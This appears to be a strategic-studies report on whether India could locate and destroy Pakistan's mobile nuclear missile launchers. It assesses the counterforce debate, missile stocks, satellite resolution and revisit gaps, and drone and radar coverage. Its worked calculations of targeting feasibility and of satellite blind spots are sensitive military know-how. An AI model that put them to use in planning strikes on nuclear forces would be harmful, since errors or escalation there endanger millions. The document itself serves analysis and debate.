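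India is also working on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. In May 2026 it ran a long test of a combustor for a hypersonic missile engine, according to StratPost's *India Tests Agni MIRV, Hypersonic Engine*.

India has not yet brought its conventional missiles under one command. General Bipin Rawat, then its most senior officer, said in September 2021 that India was considering a rocket force. In January 2026 the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, was still calling for one (The Week, *India plans rocket missile force*, 2026). He said India had yet to decide whether the army, the defence ministry or the chief of defence staff would control it, according to the military magazine SP's MAI. The missiles were still spread across the three services in August 2026, when Sivan (2026) also argued for a single force in *Closing the Conventional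 Gap*.

Production may be a bigger constraint than organisation. The state-owned company that builds most of India's missiles cannot keep up with orders, according to The Week's *Increasing demand from allies means India set to open the missile sector* (2026). Rana (2026) reported in *India bets on private industry to build missile stockpiles* that in August 2026 the defence minister cleared DRDO to transfer the technology for all its conventional missiles to Indian industry. A conventional attack on Pakistan's nuclear forces would use up missiles quickly, so the idea that India could disarm Pakistan without nuclear weapons depends partly on these stockpiles.

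### Disarming Pakistan with conventional missiles

Vice Admiral Vijay Shankar, another former commander of India's nuclear forces, proposed a version of this idea in a 2014 article. According to Clary and Narang, he accepted that India might have to attack Pakistani nuclear weapons to limit the damage they could do, but thought conventional weapons would be enough. In the article's title, he called such weapons "an essential consort" to no first use, since using them would not break the pledge.

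Clary and Narang disagreed for two reasons. India would need so many conventional missiles that nuclear ones would be cheaper. It would also seldom know exactly where a launcher was, and a conventional warhead has to land closer to a launcher than a nuclear one does to destroy it. A truck moving at 40 km/h travels 4 km during a six-minute BrahMos flight.

India could also use the two kinds of weapon together. In *The Debate Over Indian Nuclear Strategy is Heating Up*, a response to Narang's earlier statement of the thesis, Lalwani and Haegeland (2017) suggested that Indian leaders might persuade themselves that they needed nuclear missiles for only 15 to 30 strategic targets. Conventional missiles and aircraft could attack the rest, including the Nasr batteries. They therefore thought that an Indian assurance that it would target Pakistan's nuclear weapons only by conventional means would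 frighten Pakistan more, since it would reveal that India had a second way to attack them.

Pakistani scholars also use the admiral's term, "strategic non-nuclear weapons", but treat these weapons as a threat. Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025), in *India's Acquisition of Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons in the Third Nuclear Age*, define them as mainly conventional systems that achieve strategic effects without crossing the nuclear threshold. Their main example is BrahMos. They say India has linked it to its radar imaging satellites in a "robust kill chain", which covers every step from finding a target to hitting it. They interpret the Indian strikes of May 2025 as counterforce strikes.

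That reading depends on a loose definition of counterforce. Khan and her co-authors apply the term to attacks on any military asset, and to Pakistan's own rocket fire at India in that conflict. But an attack on an airfield may be part of a disarming strike or simply part of an air war. Their category of counterforce weapons is also loose, since it includes cyberattacks, lasers, missile defences and systems that use artificial intelligence. To argue that India's 2003 doctrine allows for such weapons, they quote a sentence about not being the first to "initiate" a nuclear strike, but that sentence comes from the 1999 draft.

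The narrower point about BrahMos is harder to dismiss, because the 2025 strikes showed that India could hit runways and buildings deep inside Pakistan with precision. Launcher garages, tunnel entrances and command posts are similar targets, but India would have to know where they are and strike before the launchers leave.

### China as the explanation

India could have acquired much of this with China in mind. Clary and Narang accepted that this was true of the longest-range missiles, but argued that a set of other capabilities "seem singularly dedicated to Pakistan". They noted that India had tested even the K-4, a submarine-launched missile meant to reach China, over shorter distances and on altered flight paths better suited to striking Pakistan.

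Events since 2019 have weakened that reply on conventional missiles. Rawat raised the idea of a rocket force during the standoff between Indian and Chinese troops that followed the deadly clash at Galwan, in the Himalayas, and India first tested the Pralay three months later. In 2026, The Statesman reported, Dwivedi justified the force by pointing out that both Pakistan and China had one. CSIS's *The Integrated Rocket Force (IRF) as India's Bid for Conventional Deterrence* also presents it as a response to having two nuclear-armed neighbours.

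China probably explains a large part of India's missile buying, but that does little to reassure Pakistan, because a missile bought to hit Chinese bases in Tibet can also reach the Pakistani city of Gujranwala. India also gives China less attention than Indian leaders' speeches suggest. By one count that Tarapore cites, 20 Indian army divisions face Pakistan and 16 face China.

### Scientists and bureaucratic drift

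Another explanation is that India's weapons scientists develop whatever they can, and the strategy for using it is worked out later. A reviewer for South Asian Voices supported this with two examples. In the 1960s DRDO won approval for an anti-aircraft missile without formally asking the armed forces what they needed. In 1971 India's leaders planned a missile with a range of 8,000 km, again without military advice.

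The same reviewer objected to using missile accuracy as evidence at all. Missiles have become more accurate everywhere, including in China, and no country is known to have refused the improvement. By Clary and Narang's standard, India would have to hold back its own technology to prove that it planned only to retaliate. This objection is strong, because accurate missiles are not evidence of a first-strike option if India would have bought them for retaliation alone.

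Clary and Narang rejected drift as an explanation. They argued that a poor country with many unmet military needs would not keep paying for such expensive systems without a purpose, and that drift could not explain why retired generals and officials were talking about pre-emption. The political scientist Mahesh Shankar was unconvinced in *Article Review 127* (2019), written for a scholarly forum. He pointed out that countries do waste money on weapons, and that Narang himself had made the drift argument about DRDO in 2013. If only the officials' statements had changed since then, the new thesis rested mostly on them.

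More recent evidence also favours drift. Tarapore describes a defence establishment that has never published a national security strategy and makes many of its planning decisions through yearly bargaining between the services and the bureaucracy. India has discussed a rocket force for five years without creating one, although a government set on disarming Pakistan would have good reason to put its strike missiles under a single commander. According to MP-IDSA, the head of DRDO said in 2026 that it was ready to test a missile with a range of more than 10,000 km as soon as the government approved. Disarming Pakistan would not require that range, and the extra range would not help India find mobile launchers, although Masood and colleagues treat the missile as further evidence of a counterforce posture.

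Clary and Narang's best point against the drift theory is that it isn't reassuring. If they are wrong about intent, India may be taking on the dangers of a first-strike posture without having decided it wants one.

### Retired officials and actual policy

The thesis relies heavily on statements by Menon, Nagal and Parrikar, none of whom spoke for the government. Mahesh Shankar doubted that the opinions of three people, however senior, could establish a change of policy. People who want a doctrine changed also tend to speak up more than those content with it, so a collection of public remarks will exaggerate the demand for change. Indian critics had complained in 2017 that American analysts were cherry-picking remarks from a lively democratic debate.

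In the traditional account of Indian strategy, the force is meant to "ride out and survive a first attack and retaliate later", as the Delhi scholar Rajesh Rajagopalan put it in 2008. Clary and Narang quote his words as the position India may be leaving behind.

Lalwani and Haegeland replied that Menon and Nagal had chosen their words carefully, in publications that gave them time to revise, and knew how others would read them. Clary and Narang added that the government had let the statements stand. That point is weaker now, because ministers and diplomats have since reaffirmed no first use. But no first use only limits when India would fire and leaves its choice of targets open, so it doesn't rule out a disarming strike after a Nasr attack.

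The hints could also be a bluff, meant to push Pakistan into ruinous military spending. Clary and Narang considered this possible but unlikely, because Pakistan would probably respond by keeping more weapons on the move and at higher readiness, which would endanger India more than the bluff could help it.

### The shortage of warheads

The remaining objection, as the reviewer for South Asian Voices pointed out, is that a disarming strike takes far more warheads than retaliation. India would have to aim several at some targets, waste others on decoys and keep a reserve to deter Pakistan from using any weapons it had left. It would also need enough for China.

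SIPRI assigns 104 Indian warheads to land-based ballistic missiles. Using two on each of the 30 targets in Lalwani and Haegeland's upper figure would take 60, which is possible but would leave few for China. That total depends heavily on Pakistan's launchers staying together in their garrisons. If all 76 longer-range launchers dispersed, India would need 152 warheads to aim two at each, even if it knew exactly where they were. Clary and Narang estimated that India might also need nearly 100 warheads just to cover the airfields that Pakistan's aircraft could use in a crisis.

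Lalwani and Haegeland answered that Indian leaders might settle for the smaller list of targets and hope that conventional weapons and missile defences would deal with the rest. This addresses what leaders might believe, but doesn't show that a strike would work. The shortage makes a successful strike unlikely, especially after Pakistan has dispersed its forces. It does less to rule out an attempt by leaders who think most of the launchers are still at their bases.

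### The thesis after May 2025

Clary and Narang's argument began with India's inability to punish Pakistan for terrorism without risking nuclear war. In May 2025 India struck deep into Pakistan with conventional missiles, hit at least eleven air bases by Tarapore's count, and stopped after four days. Neither side used nuclear weapons. This weakens the original motive for a first-strike option, because India has less need to destroy Pakistan's arsenal if it can retaliate while that arsenal is intact.

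However, Tarapore does not think India has escaped its problem. Modi has all but committed India to a military response to the next major attack, and has said India will no longer distinguish between militants and the Pakistani army. Tarapore therefore expects the next conflict to start with the two armed forces fighting each other, and both sides trying to strike hard early. In such a war, an Indian campaign against air bases and command posts would use many of the same missiles, and hit some of the same targets, that Pakistan would expect in the opening hours of a disarming strike.

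## What India's satellites can see

An Indian missile crew needs coordinates to hit a Pakistani mobile missile launcher. Satellites are the only sensors that can observe every part of Pakistan in peacetime, since aircraft and drones would have to enter its airspace. India has high-resolution cameras and a few radar satellites in orbit, but too few to track a launcher continuously. Two failures have also grounded the rocket that India relies on to put more satellites in orbit.

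### From a pass overhead to a set of coordinates

A typical imaging satellite flies about 500 km up and circles the Earth in roughly 95 minutes. Its track crosses the ground at about 7 km a second, so it passes the whole length of Pakistan, some 1,400 km, in 200 seconds. Finding a launcher takes five steps:

1. Controllers choose what to photograph before the satellite arrives, because its camera takes in only a narrow strip of ground.
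2. The satellite records an image, either with a telescope and a digital sensor or with radar.
3. It sends the image to a ground station by radio.
4. Software corrects distortions and lines the image up with a map, so that every point has coordinates.
5. An analyst or a computer program looks for a launcher, compares the image with older ones of the same place, and passes the position to whoever is planning the strike.

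India has an advantage in the third step because Pakistan is next door. A ground station near Delhi can receive data from a satellite 500 km up when it is as far as 2,400 km away, so a satellite over Pakistan could start sending at once. Transmission time depends on how much ground the image covers. Suppose the camera images a strip 16 km wide, each pixel covers 0.3 m of ground and takes 10 bits, and the radio link carries a gigabit a second.

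- One garrison, 10 km by 10 km: 1.1 billion pixels, or 11 seconds of transmission.
- One strip along the whole of Pakistan, 16 km by 1,400 km: about 250 billion pixels, or 42 minutes.

The long strip covers only about 3 per cent of the country, and the satellite drops below the station's horizon after about ten minutes. These inputs are illustrative, and compression would shorten both times. Even so, a satellite can check a known garrison far more easily than it can search a whole country.

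### Detail at 3 m, 1 m and 0.3 m

An image's resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. A large missile launcher, about 15 m long and 3 m wide, covers the following numbers of pixels at each resolution.

| Resolution | Pixels on the truck | What an analyst can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 5 × 1 | Something long is there; it could be a launcher, a bus or a trailer |
| 1 m | 15 × 3 | It is a heavy vehicle and not a car; its outline may hint at its load |
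| 0.3 m | 50 × 10 | The cab and the missile or its tube are visible, and often the type of launcher |

The surroundings help a good deal. Five grey pixels outside a known missile garage mean more than the same five pixels on a motorway.

A telescope's resolution depends on its height and the width of its mirror. The smallest detail it can separate is about 1.22 × λ × h ÷ D, where λ is the wavelength of the light (0.55 millionths of a metre for green), h is the height and D is the mirror's diameter. With a mirror 1.2 m across:

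- From 500 km: 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 500,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.28 m.
- From 36,000 km: 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 36,000,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 20 m.

A satellite at 36,000 km keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region all day, which would be ideal for following trucks. But it would need a mirror 24 m wide to see details 1 m across. India therefore has to look for launchers from low orbits, where each satellite is overhead for only a few minutes at a time.

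### Night, cloud and tree cover

Optical cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Most optical satellites also cross a given place at about the same local time, usually mid-morning, so that shadows look alike across images. Thermal cameras can work at night, but they show much less detail.

A radar imaging satellite illuminates the ground with its own radio pulses, which pass through cloud. It records the echoes as it flies, and a computer combines them as if a single antenna several kilometres long had received them, which makes the image sharp along the line of flight. Sharpness across the line of flight depends on the pulse's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it contains. The smallest difference in distance from the satellite that the radar can distinguish is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 300 megahertz gives 0.5 m.

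Metal trucks reflect radar strongly, but so do fences, pylons and ordinary lorries. Radar images are also grainy and harder to read than photographs. Analysts often compare two images of the same place to see what has changed.

Leaves scatter the 3 cm waves that many radar satellites use. Waves of about 24 cm partly penetrate a forest canopy, but the images are usually less detailed. Trees cover only about 5 per cent of Pakistan, so they matter less there than roofs and tunnels, which hide a truck from both cameras and imaging radar. A satellite can still photograph a garage, its doors and any fresh tracks outside.

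### India's satellites in late 2026

India had 26 military satellites of all kinds in early 2024 and China had 245, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies count reported in *India plans to spend $3 billion on space* (Arthur, 2024). Few of India's 26 can photograph a truck. India also uses satellites that the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), its civilian space agency, describes as tools for farming, mapping and disaster relief. *ISRO's comeback with the successful launch of EOS-05* (Lele, 2026) suggests that most of ISRO's Earth Observation Satellite (EOS) series could serve both civilian and military users.

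The table lists the main satellites relevant to finding targets on land, including recent losses. The status of the EOS satellites comes from Lele's September 2026 list. India says little about the health of the older satellites, and most are past their five-year design life.

| Satellite | Launch | Sensor | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartosat-2C, 2D, 2E, 2F | June 2016 to January 2018 | Optical, about 0.65 m | Past planned life; current health unclear |
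| EMISAT | 1 April 2019 | Signals interception | Current health unclear |
| RISAT-2B | 22 May 2019 | Radar, reportedly under 1 m | Past planned life; current health unclear |
| Cartosat-3 | 27 November 2019 | Optical, about 0.3 m | Past planned life; current health unclear |
| RISAT-2BR1 | 11 December 2019 | Radar, reportedly under 1 m | Past planned life; current health unclear |
| EOS-01 | 7 November 2020 | Radar | Working |
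| EOS-04 (RISAT-1A) | 14 February 2022 | Radar, about 1 m at best | Working |
| EOS-09 (RISAT-1B) | 18 May 2025 | Radar | Failed to reach orbit |
| EOS-N1 | 12 January 2026 | Hyperspectral | Failed to reach orbit |
| Mission Drishti (private) | 3 May 2026 | Optical and radar | Lost contact |
| EOS-05 | 4 September 2026 | Optical, about 42 m | In orbit |

Cartosat-3 has the best camera on this list, and its 0.3 m resolution is probably enough to identify a launcher parked in the open, but India has only one. Unlike the others, EMISAT picks up radio and radar transmissions and helps India locate their sources. It is useful against air-defence radars, which have to transmit to work, but it can't detect a missile truck whose crew keeps the radio off.

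Some called EOS-05 a spy satellite because it is India's first imaging satellite for the 36,000 km orbit. ISRO rejected the label, although its chairman said the satellite would provide "strategic data", according to The Pioneer's *ISRO Launches EOS-05, India's First Imaging Satellite in Geosynchronous Orbit* (2026). EOS-05 can't find launchers, because one pixel of its sharpest sensor covers about 1,760 square metres and a launcher takes up 45, or some 2.5 per cent of the pixel. Its frequent wide views could show floods, large fires or weather over a target. Knowing the weather would help India decide when to use its optical satellites.

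Private companies have not yet filled the gaps. The Bengaluru start-up GalaxEye built the Mission Drishti satellite to combine optical and radar images, which would make the radar images easier to interpret. A solar storm cut off communication with the satellite after launch, according to IANS's *GalaxEye to Launch Two OptoSAR Satellites in 24 Months* (2026), and the company plans two successors by mid-2028.

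### The failures of May 2025 and January 2026

India launches most of its surveillance satellites on the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), a four-stage rocket with a long record of success. On 18 May 2025, eight days after the fighting with Pakistan ended, a PSLV carrying EOS-09 lost pressure in its third-stage motor, and the satellite never reached orbit. The loss left India without a satellite meant for all-weather surveillance, according to The Week's *ISRO EOS-09 mission failure* (2025).

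The next PSLV failed on 12 January 2026, again during the third stage, with 16 satellites aboard. India's defence research agency, DRDO, had built the main one, EOS-N1, which carried a hyperspectral camera. Such a camera splits light into many narrow bands of colour, so it can distinguish materials that look alike to the eye, such as green paint and living leaves. This could have helped India see through camouflage. The failure was also the first time ISRO had failed a foreign customer since it began launching foreign satellites in 1999, according to ThePrint's *ISRO's 2026 launch was the first time it failed* (2026).

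ISRO then launched nothing for nearly eight months. Lele calls a complete pause unnecessary, because the larger rocket that eventually carried EOS-05 does not use the hardware that seems to have failed. EOS-05 replaced a satellite that India lost in August 2021. If replacing one satellite takes five years, India could not expect to replace satellites lost in a war before the war ended.

ISRO changed the nozzle and seals of the PSLV's third stage and test-fired a strengthened version on the ground on 12 November 2026, according to Jspace News' *ISRO completes static test of strengthened PSLV third stage* (2026). More tests are to follow. Hindustan Times' *India eyes early-2027 launch of PSLV workhorse rocket after two failures* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that ISRO aims to fly the rocket again in early 2027. ISRO's chairman expects the first PSLV built entirely by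 industry to fly in the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Space Sector Eyes Historic Milestone With First Fully Industry-Built PSLV Launch* (2026). The companies HAL and L&T are building five of these rockets.

The Carnegie Endowment judged in January 2026 that India probably could not replace the PSLV for now, because so many of its military and dual-use satellites depend on it. *Skyroot Aerospace Makes History for India With First Launch Success* (Jewett, 2026) reports that a private alternative, Skyroot's Vikram-1, reached orbit on its first attempt in July. But Vikram-1 can lift only a few hundred kilograms, and EOS-09, the satellite India lost, weighed about 1,700 kg. Vikram-1 would be better suited to launching a constellation of small satellites than a replacement for EOS-09.

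### Fifty-two satellites under SBS-III

India's main answer to the shortage is the third phase of its Space-Based Surveillance programme (SBS-III). ISRO built all the satellites for the first two phases. In October 2024 the Cabinet Committee on Security, the group of senior ministers that decides on defence, approved 52 more for ₹26,968 crore (about $3.2 billion), an average of roughly $62 million each.

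ISRO is to build 21 of the satellites, and private companies are to build the other 31. Three firms will share the private work, military sources told Deccan Herald (2025), and ISRO will develop some of its own satellites with France. The military's Defence Space Agency will operate the system. An official quoted in The Mirror Asia's *India fast-tracks border surveillance satellites* (2025) said the new satellites would add radar imaging that works day and night, in all weather.

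In February 2025, Deccan Herald's sources expected the first batch of satellites by 2027–28. After the May fighting, the government pressed ISRO and the companies to go faster, and the official cited by The Mirror Asia expected the first launches by 2026. *India to Launch 52 Military Satellites After Operation Sindoor*, in India's World, put the first launch in April 2026 and the completion of the set in 2029.

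April 2026 passed with the PSLV still grounded. On 27 November General N.S. Raja Subramani, the Chief of Defence Staff and India's most senior officer, still spoke of what would happen when SBS-III "comes in", according to webindia123's *Must factor China-Pakistan space connection into calculus* (2026). He blamed slow procedures, not a lack of money, and wanted India to move faster partly because Pakistan could expect help from China's satellites. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), reporting the same speech, also treats the programme as not yet operational.

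Finishing SBS-III by the end of 2029 now looks very hard. India would have to launch about 17 of the satellites a year from January 2027. *India's 50-Launch Space Ambition* (Vatsa 2026) puts the country's current rate at about five launches a year, so each rocket would have to carry three or four SBS-III satellites, and no other payload could take priority. The government wants 50 launches a year by 2030, but that would require new launch pads, factories and test facilities. India could also buy launches abroad, as GalaxEye did when it put Mission Drishti on an American rocket, but it would have to be willing to hand over military satellites to a foreign launch company.

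### The gap between one look and the next

The revisit gap is the time between consecutive looks at the same place. If N satellites each get k usable looks a day, the average gap in hours is 24 ÷ (N × k). For example, if each satellite gets two usable looks a day at a given garrison, the average gap is 12 ÷ N hours.

- All 52 SBS-III satellites: 24 ÷ (52 × 2) ≈ 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes.
- 15 radar satellites: 24 ÷ (15 × 2) = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes.
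- EOS-01 and EOS-04 alone: 24 ÷ (2 × 2) = 6 hours.

On the same assumption, EOS-09 would have cut the last figure from six hours to four. If RISAT-2B and RISAT-2BR1 still work, the average is now about three hours.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The figure of 15 radar satellites is an assumption, and the 14-minute figure is too generous because optical satellites cannot see at night or through cloud. Some of the 52 satellites may not take close-up pictures. Wikiwand's *Space Based Surveillance project (India)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes a mix of low and 36,000 km orbits and says the constellation will also carry communications for long-range drones.

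The average also doesn't show that passes bunch together, which is the most important problem for an attacker. Many radar satellites follow the line between day and night to keep their solar panels in sunlight, so they cross any given place around six in the morning and six in the evening. Suppose all 15 did this and made their passes within two hours, twice a day. The average gap would still be 48 minutes, but India would get a look about every nine minutes for two hours and then none for the next ten hours.

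A truck leaving its garage at a random moment would then have an 83 per cent chance of leaving during one of the ten-hour gaps. On average, India would wait more than four hours for the next pass. If the passes were evenly spaced, the average wait would be 24 minutes, but a truck driving at 40 km/h could still travel 16 km in that time.

India can spread its satellites over different orbits to reduce the bunching. RISAT-2B, RISAT-2BR1 and EOS-01 fly in orbits tilted at about 37 degrees, which keeps them over the latitudes of Pakistan and India for more of each day than a polar orbit would. Each can pass near a Pakistani garrison on several orbits in a row, about 95 minutes apart. The Earth's rotation then carries the garrison away from the satellite's track for many hours. A larger constellation could cover those hours, but only if India chooses its orbits for that purpose and most of the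 satellites work.

Pakistan can also predict when India's satellites will pass overhead. Other governments and amateur observers track satellites and publish their orbits, so a launcher crew can stay under a roof during each pass. The more satellites India has, the less time crews have to move unseen between passes.

### Processing in orbit and moving trucks

A satellite with a suitable computer could search its own images and send down only what it found. A picture of one suspected truck, 100 m by 100 m at 0.3 m resolution, contains about 110,000 pixels and would take around a thousandth of a second to send on the link assumed above, compared with 42 minutes for a full strip along Pakistan. Searching onboard would help India most in wide searches, since images of a single garrison already take only seconds to send. But analysts would see only what the software selected, so if it missed a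 truck under a net, they would have no picture in which to find it.

Imaging radar misplaces moving trucks, and faster processing does not fix this. The radar works out where an object lies along the satellite's track from small shifts in the frequency of its echo. A truck's own motion adds another shift, so the truck appears in the wrong place in the image. The error is roughly the distance to the truck, multiplied by the truck's speed towards or away from the radar and divided by the satellite's speed. For a truck 700 km away that is approaching at 5 m/s, the error is 700,000 × 5 ÷ 7,600, or about 460 m, so a conventional missile aimed at the truck's apparent position would miss.

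Moving-target radar uses this effect. In one common design, the satellite carries two antennas, one behind the other, and the second reaches the first one's position a fraction of a second later. A computer subtracts one set of echoes from the other, which cancels out buildings and parked vehicles and leaves anything that moved in between. Doing this from orbit takes a large antenna, a lot of power and very precise timing, because the satellite moves several hundred times faster than the truck. No Indian satellite is publicly known to do it. The official in The Mirror Asia's report spoke of radar imaging, which works best on trucks that have stopped.

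## Drones and radar aircraft over Pakistan

A satellite passes over a Pakistani garrison in minutes and may not return for hours, but a large drone can circle near the garrison for more than a day. The drone could therefore follow a missile truck from its garage, so India would not have to search for it. But the drone would usually have to fly inside Pakistan, where fighters and missiles can shoot it down.

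### Following a truck from the gate

Clary and Narang describe how a single drone could circle over a suspected weapons store and use its radar's moving-target mode to detect every vehicle that drives away. The radar could then make a detailed picture of one vehicle while it is still moving, using the vehicle's turning and rocking to tell its parts apart. They thought a modern radar could probably distinguish a large launcher from ordinary lorries even in heavier traffic.

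Aircraft are better at this than satellites partly because they are slow. A radar beam has some width, and as the radar flies along, the ground at the front edge of the beam seems to approach while the ground at the rear edge seems to recede. A truck stands out only if it moves towards or away from the radar faster than the ground appears to. That threshold is roughly v × λ ÷ 2L, where v is the radar's speed, λ is the wavelength and L is the length of the antenna. With 3 cm waves:

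- Drone at 40 m/s with a 1 m antenna: 40 × 0.03 ÷ 2 = 0.6 m/s, slower than walking pace.
- Satellite at 7,600 m/s with a 5 m antenna: 7,600 × 0.03 ÷ 10 ≈ 23 m/s, or 82 km/h.

A second antenna lowers both figures, but the drone starts with a large advantage. If it checks a road every ten seconds, a truck driving at 40 km/h moves about 110 m between checks, which is close enough to link the sightings unless traffic is dense.

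The operator can still lose track of a truck, because a moving-target display doesn't show trucks that have stopped or are driving straight across the radar beam. Ordinary radar images can show a parked truck, and a second drone at a different angle can detect one crossing the first drone's beam. Neither method identifies the original truck if it enters a tunnel or a large shed and several similar trucks come out.

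The drone also has to send its data to a ground station. A direct radio link needs a clear line of sight, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. For a drone 9 km up, the horizon is √(2 × 6,371 × 9) ≈ 340 km away, where 6,371 km is the Earth's radius. Beyond that, the drone needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay the signal. Moving-target reports are short (a position, a speed and a time), but live video needs a much faster link.

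Shukla (2026) points out in *Missiles, Drones, and Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Fusion in Current Conflicts* that an enemy can jam these links. Shukla is an Indian air force officer who trained on the Searcher and Heron drones and helped set up three drone squadrons. He also complains that the Indian services' data links are incompatible, which slows them down. He was writing about air defence, but a delay matters just as much when an army drone finds a truck and an air force crew has the missile to hit it.

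### India's aircraft in late 2026

In 2003 India's best drone was the Israeli Searcher, which could not reach most of Balochistan. By 2018 India also had the Israeli Heron. Clary and Narang thought it could circle over almost any part of Pakistan. The table shows what India has now and what it plans to add.

| Aircraft | Number | State | Use against missile trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | – | In service | Range 300 km, ceiling 6,100 m; reaches eastern Pakistan |
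| Heron, Heron Mk 2 | – | In service | Range of the Heron up to 1,000 km, more with a satellite link |
| MQ-9B, leased | 4, counting 2 added in 2026 | With the navy | Mainly for watching the sea |
| MQ-9B, bought | 31 | Due January 2029 to September 2030 | Long watches from up to 15 km |
| Indian-made medium-altitude drone | 87 | Bids received | Surveillance and strikes |
| High-altitude airship | – | First approval | Very long watches from Indian airspace |
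| Ground-surveillance jet (ISTAR) | 3 | Not yet in service | Moving-target radar from Indian airspace |
| Phalcon, Netra | 6 | In service | Little; they look for aircraft |
| Netra Mk II | 6 | Due 2032–33 | May intercept radio traffic |

The American MQ-9B will be the biggest improvement in India's drones. It can fly at 50,000 feet (15 km) and stay up for 30 to 40 hours, according to Deccan Herald. India ordered 31 in October 2024, with 15 for the navy and eight each for the army and air force. The Hindu's *MQ-9B armed UAVs to be delivered by 2030* gives the price as $3.5 billion, while Naval Technology gives $4 billion. A separate maintenance agreement, mentioned in IndBiz's *India, US to finalise INR 34,500 crore deal for MQ-9B drones*, may explain the difference.

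Until then, India is leasing drones. The navy has flown two MQ-9Bs since 2020, and India has also used them to watch Chinese activity in eastern Ladakh. One ditched off Chennai in September 2024, and the company replaced it. A deal for two more will bring the leased fleet to four, according to Naval News' *Indian Navy Leases Two Additional MQ-9B SeaGuardian UAVs*.

Most aircraft in the next group are still planned purchases. About ten Indian companies bid in June 2026 to build 87 medium-altitude drones for over ₹30,000 crore, and the armed forces wrote the specifications with the Pakistani and Chinese borders in mind, according to the news agency ANI's *Rs 30,000 Crore IAF UAV Deal* (2026). Vayu Aerospace's *DAC clears Rs 3.60 lakh crore proposals* reported that in February 2026 the defence ministry's buying council approved an airship-based platform for the air force, meant to stay at high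 altitude for long periods. In March the council approved a surveillance aircraft for the army that needs no runway, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *DAC Clears Major Boost for Army, Air Force and Coast Guard Capabilities* (2026). Janes notes that such approvals are only the first step in an Indian purchase.

India's planned ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance) jet is the aircraft best suited to finding launchers. Livefist's *India's $3-billion ISTAR Takes Shape, MoD Clearance This Year* lists long-range radar imaging, detection of slow-moving objects and tracking of mobile ground targets among its functions. The trade site Defence Security Asia includes mobile missile launchers, though this is not an official statement. India approved three jets in July 2025 for ₹10,000 crore ($1.2 billion), according to The EurAsian Times' *New 'STAR' Of IAF!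 India OKs "Super Spy" Aircraft For Air Force*. In January 2026, Inshorts' *IAF pushes fast-track deal for Global 6500 ISTAR jets* still described India as "set to acquire" them.

Airborne early-warning aircraft look for other aircraft, and their radars normally filter out slow objects on the ground. India has three Israeli Phalcons and three of its own Netras, according to Kerala Kaumudi. *DRDO inks two contracts for its 'eyes in the sky' AEW&C MK-II* (Rana, 2026) reports that India needs at least 18 such aircraft and that Pakistan has about a dozen. Six larger Indian ones are expected in 2032–33, according to ANI's *Adani Defence & DRDO Partner on IAF's Next-Gen Surveillance* (2026). Janes' *India progresses AEW&C Mk 2 programme with new contracts* reports that these will also carry equipment to intercept radio and radar signals. This equipment could help find a missile convoy if its crews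 use their radios. India's shortage affects the search for launchers indirectly, because surveillance drones and jets depend on early-warning aircraft to spot approaching Pakistani fighters.

### How far India could see from its own side

India has chosen the Bombardier Global 6500 business jet for ISTAR, and it can cruise at up to 51,000 feet, or about 15.5 km, according to Indian Masterminds. From that height the horizon is √(2 × 6,371 × 15.5) ≈ 444 km away. The jet could not safely fly along the border, though. Pakistan's army said in 2021 that its Chinese-made HQ-9 missiles could hit aircraft more than 100 km away. If the jet stayed 100 km inside India:

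- Limit set by the horizon: 444 − 100 = 344 km into Pakistan.
- Limit set by a radar with a range of 250 km: 250 − 100 = 150 km into Pakistan.

The second limit is more realistic. The American E-8 Joint STARS, a converted airliner with a very large moving-target radar, had a published range of about 250 km. A radar on a business jet might not match that, and one small enough for a drone usually reaches less than 100 km. The echo from a truck weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that can detect a truck at 80 km would need to be about 95 times as sensitive or powerful to detect it at 250 km.

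Radar coverage to a depth of 150 km would include the garrisons at Gujranwala and Pano Aqil and just reach Akro. It would not include Khuzdar, which is up to 335 km from the border. Even a radar with unlimited power would struggle there, because Khuzdar lies among mountains and the beam would meet the ground at an angle of only about a tenth of a degree. Hills also block the view at shorter distances. At 250 km from the radar, the beam arrives at about 2.4 degrees, so a ridge 100 m high hides about 2.4 km of road behind it.

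Gujranwala and Pano Aqil are nearly 700 km apart, so one jet could not watch both. India would need two jets in the air around the clock, and with a fleet of three it could not keep that up for long.

Drones inside Pakistan could get closer, but India would need many of them. The US Air Force has typically assigned four large drones to keep one on station continuously. At that rate, watching six missile garrisons would take 24 drones, while India's army and air force will have 16 MQ-9Bs between them by late 2030. Heron drones could fill the gap of eight. But if a dozen trucks left a garrison's gate in different directions, the one drone watching it could not follow them all for long.

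### What happened to drones in May 2025

The best available evidence of how drones fare over defended territory in India and Pakistan comes from the fighting of May 2025, but it is poor. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, and most of the drones were not surveillance aircraft.

| What the figure counts | Number | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Indian drones shot down by 8 May | 25, later 29 | Pakistan's military |
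| Indian drones shot down, announced after the night of 8–9 May | 48 | Pakistan |
| Indian Heron shot down | 1 | Pakistan's military |
| Pakistani drones sent on the night of 7–8 May | 300–400 | Indian Army |
| Pakistani drones sent in two waves | Over 300, then about 600 | Fontanellaz |

Overt Defense's *Pakistan Claims Shootdowns Of 25 Indian Drones* (2025) gives the first Pakistani count, and The Express Tribune's *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India* gives the higher one. The Harop is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. India sent Harops and similar weapons against air-defence radars, probably with target drones as decoys. A Harop destroys itself when it attacks, and a decoy is meant to draw fire. Wreckage on Pakistani soil therefore proves that the drones arrived, but not that Pakistan shot them down.

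Pakistan admitted some damage near Lahore and four wounded soldiers. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, accepts that India disabled some radars but finds less public evidence for India's claim that it hit four air-defence sites on the second night. He relies heavily on the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* for these exchanges, so the two accounts are not independent.

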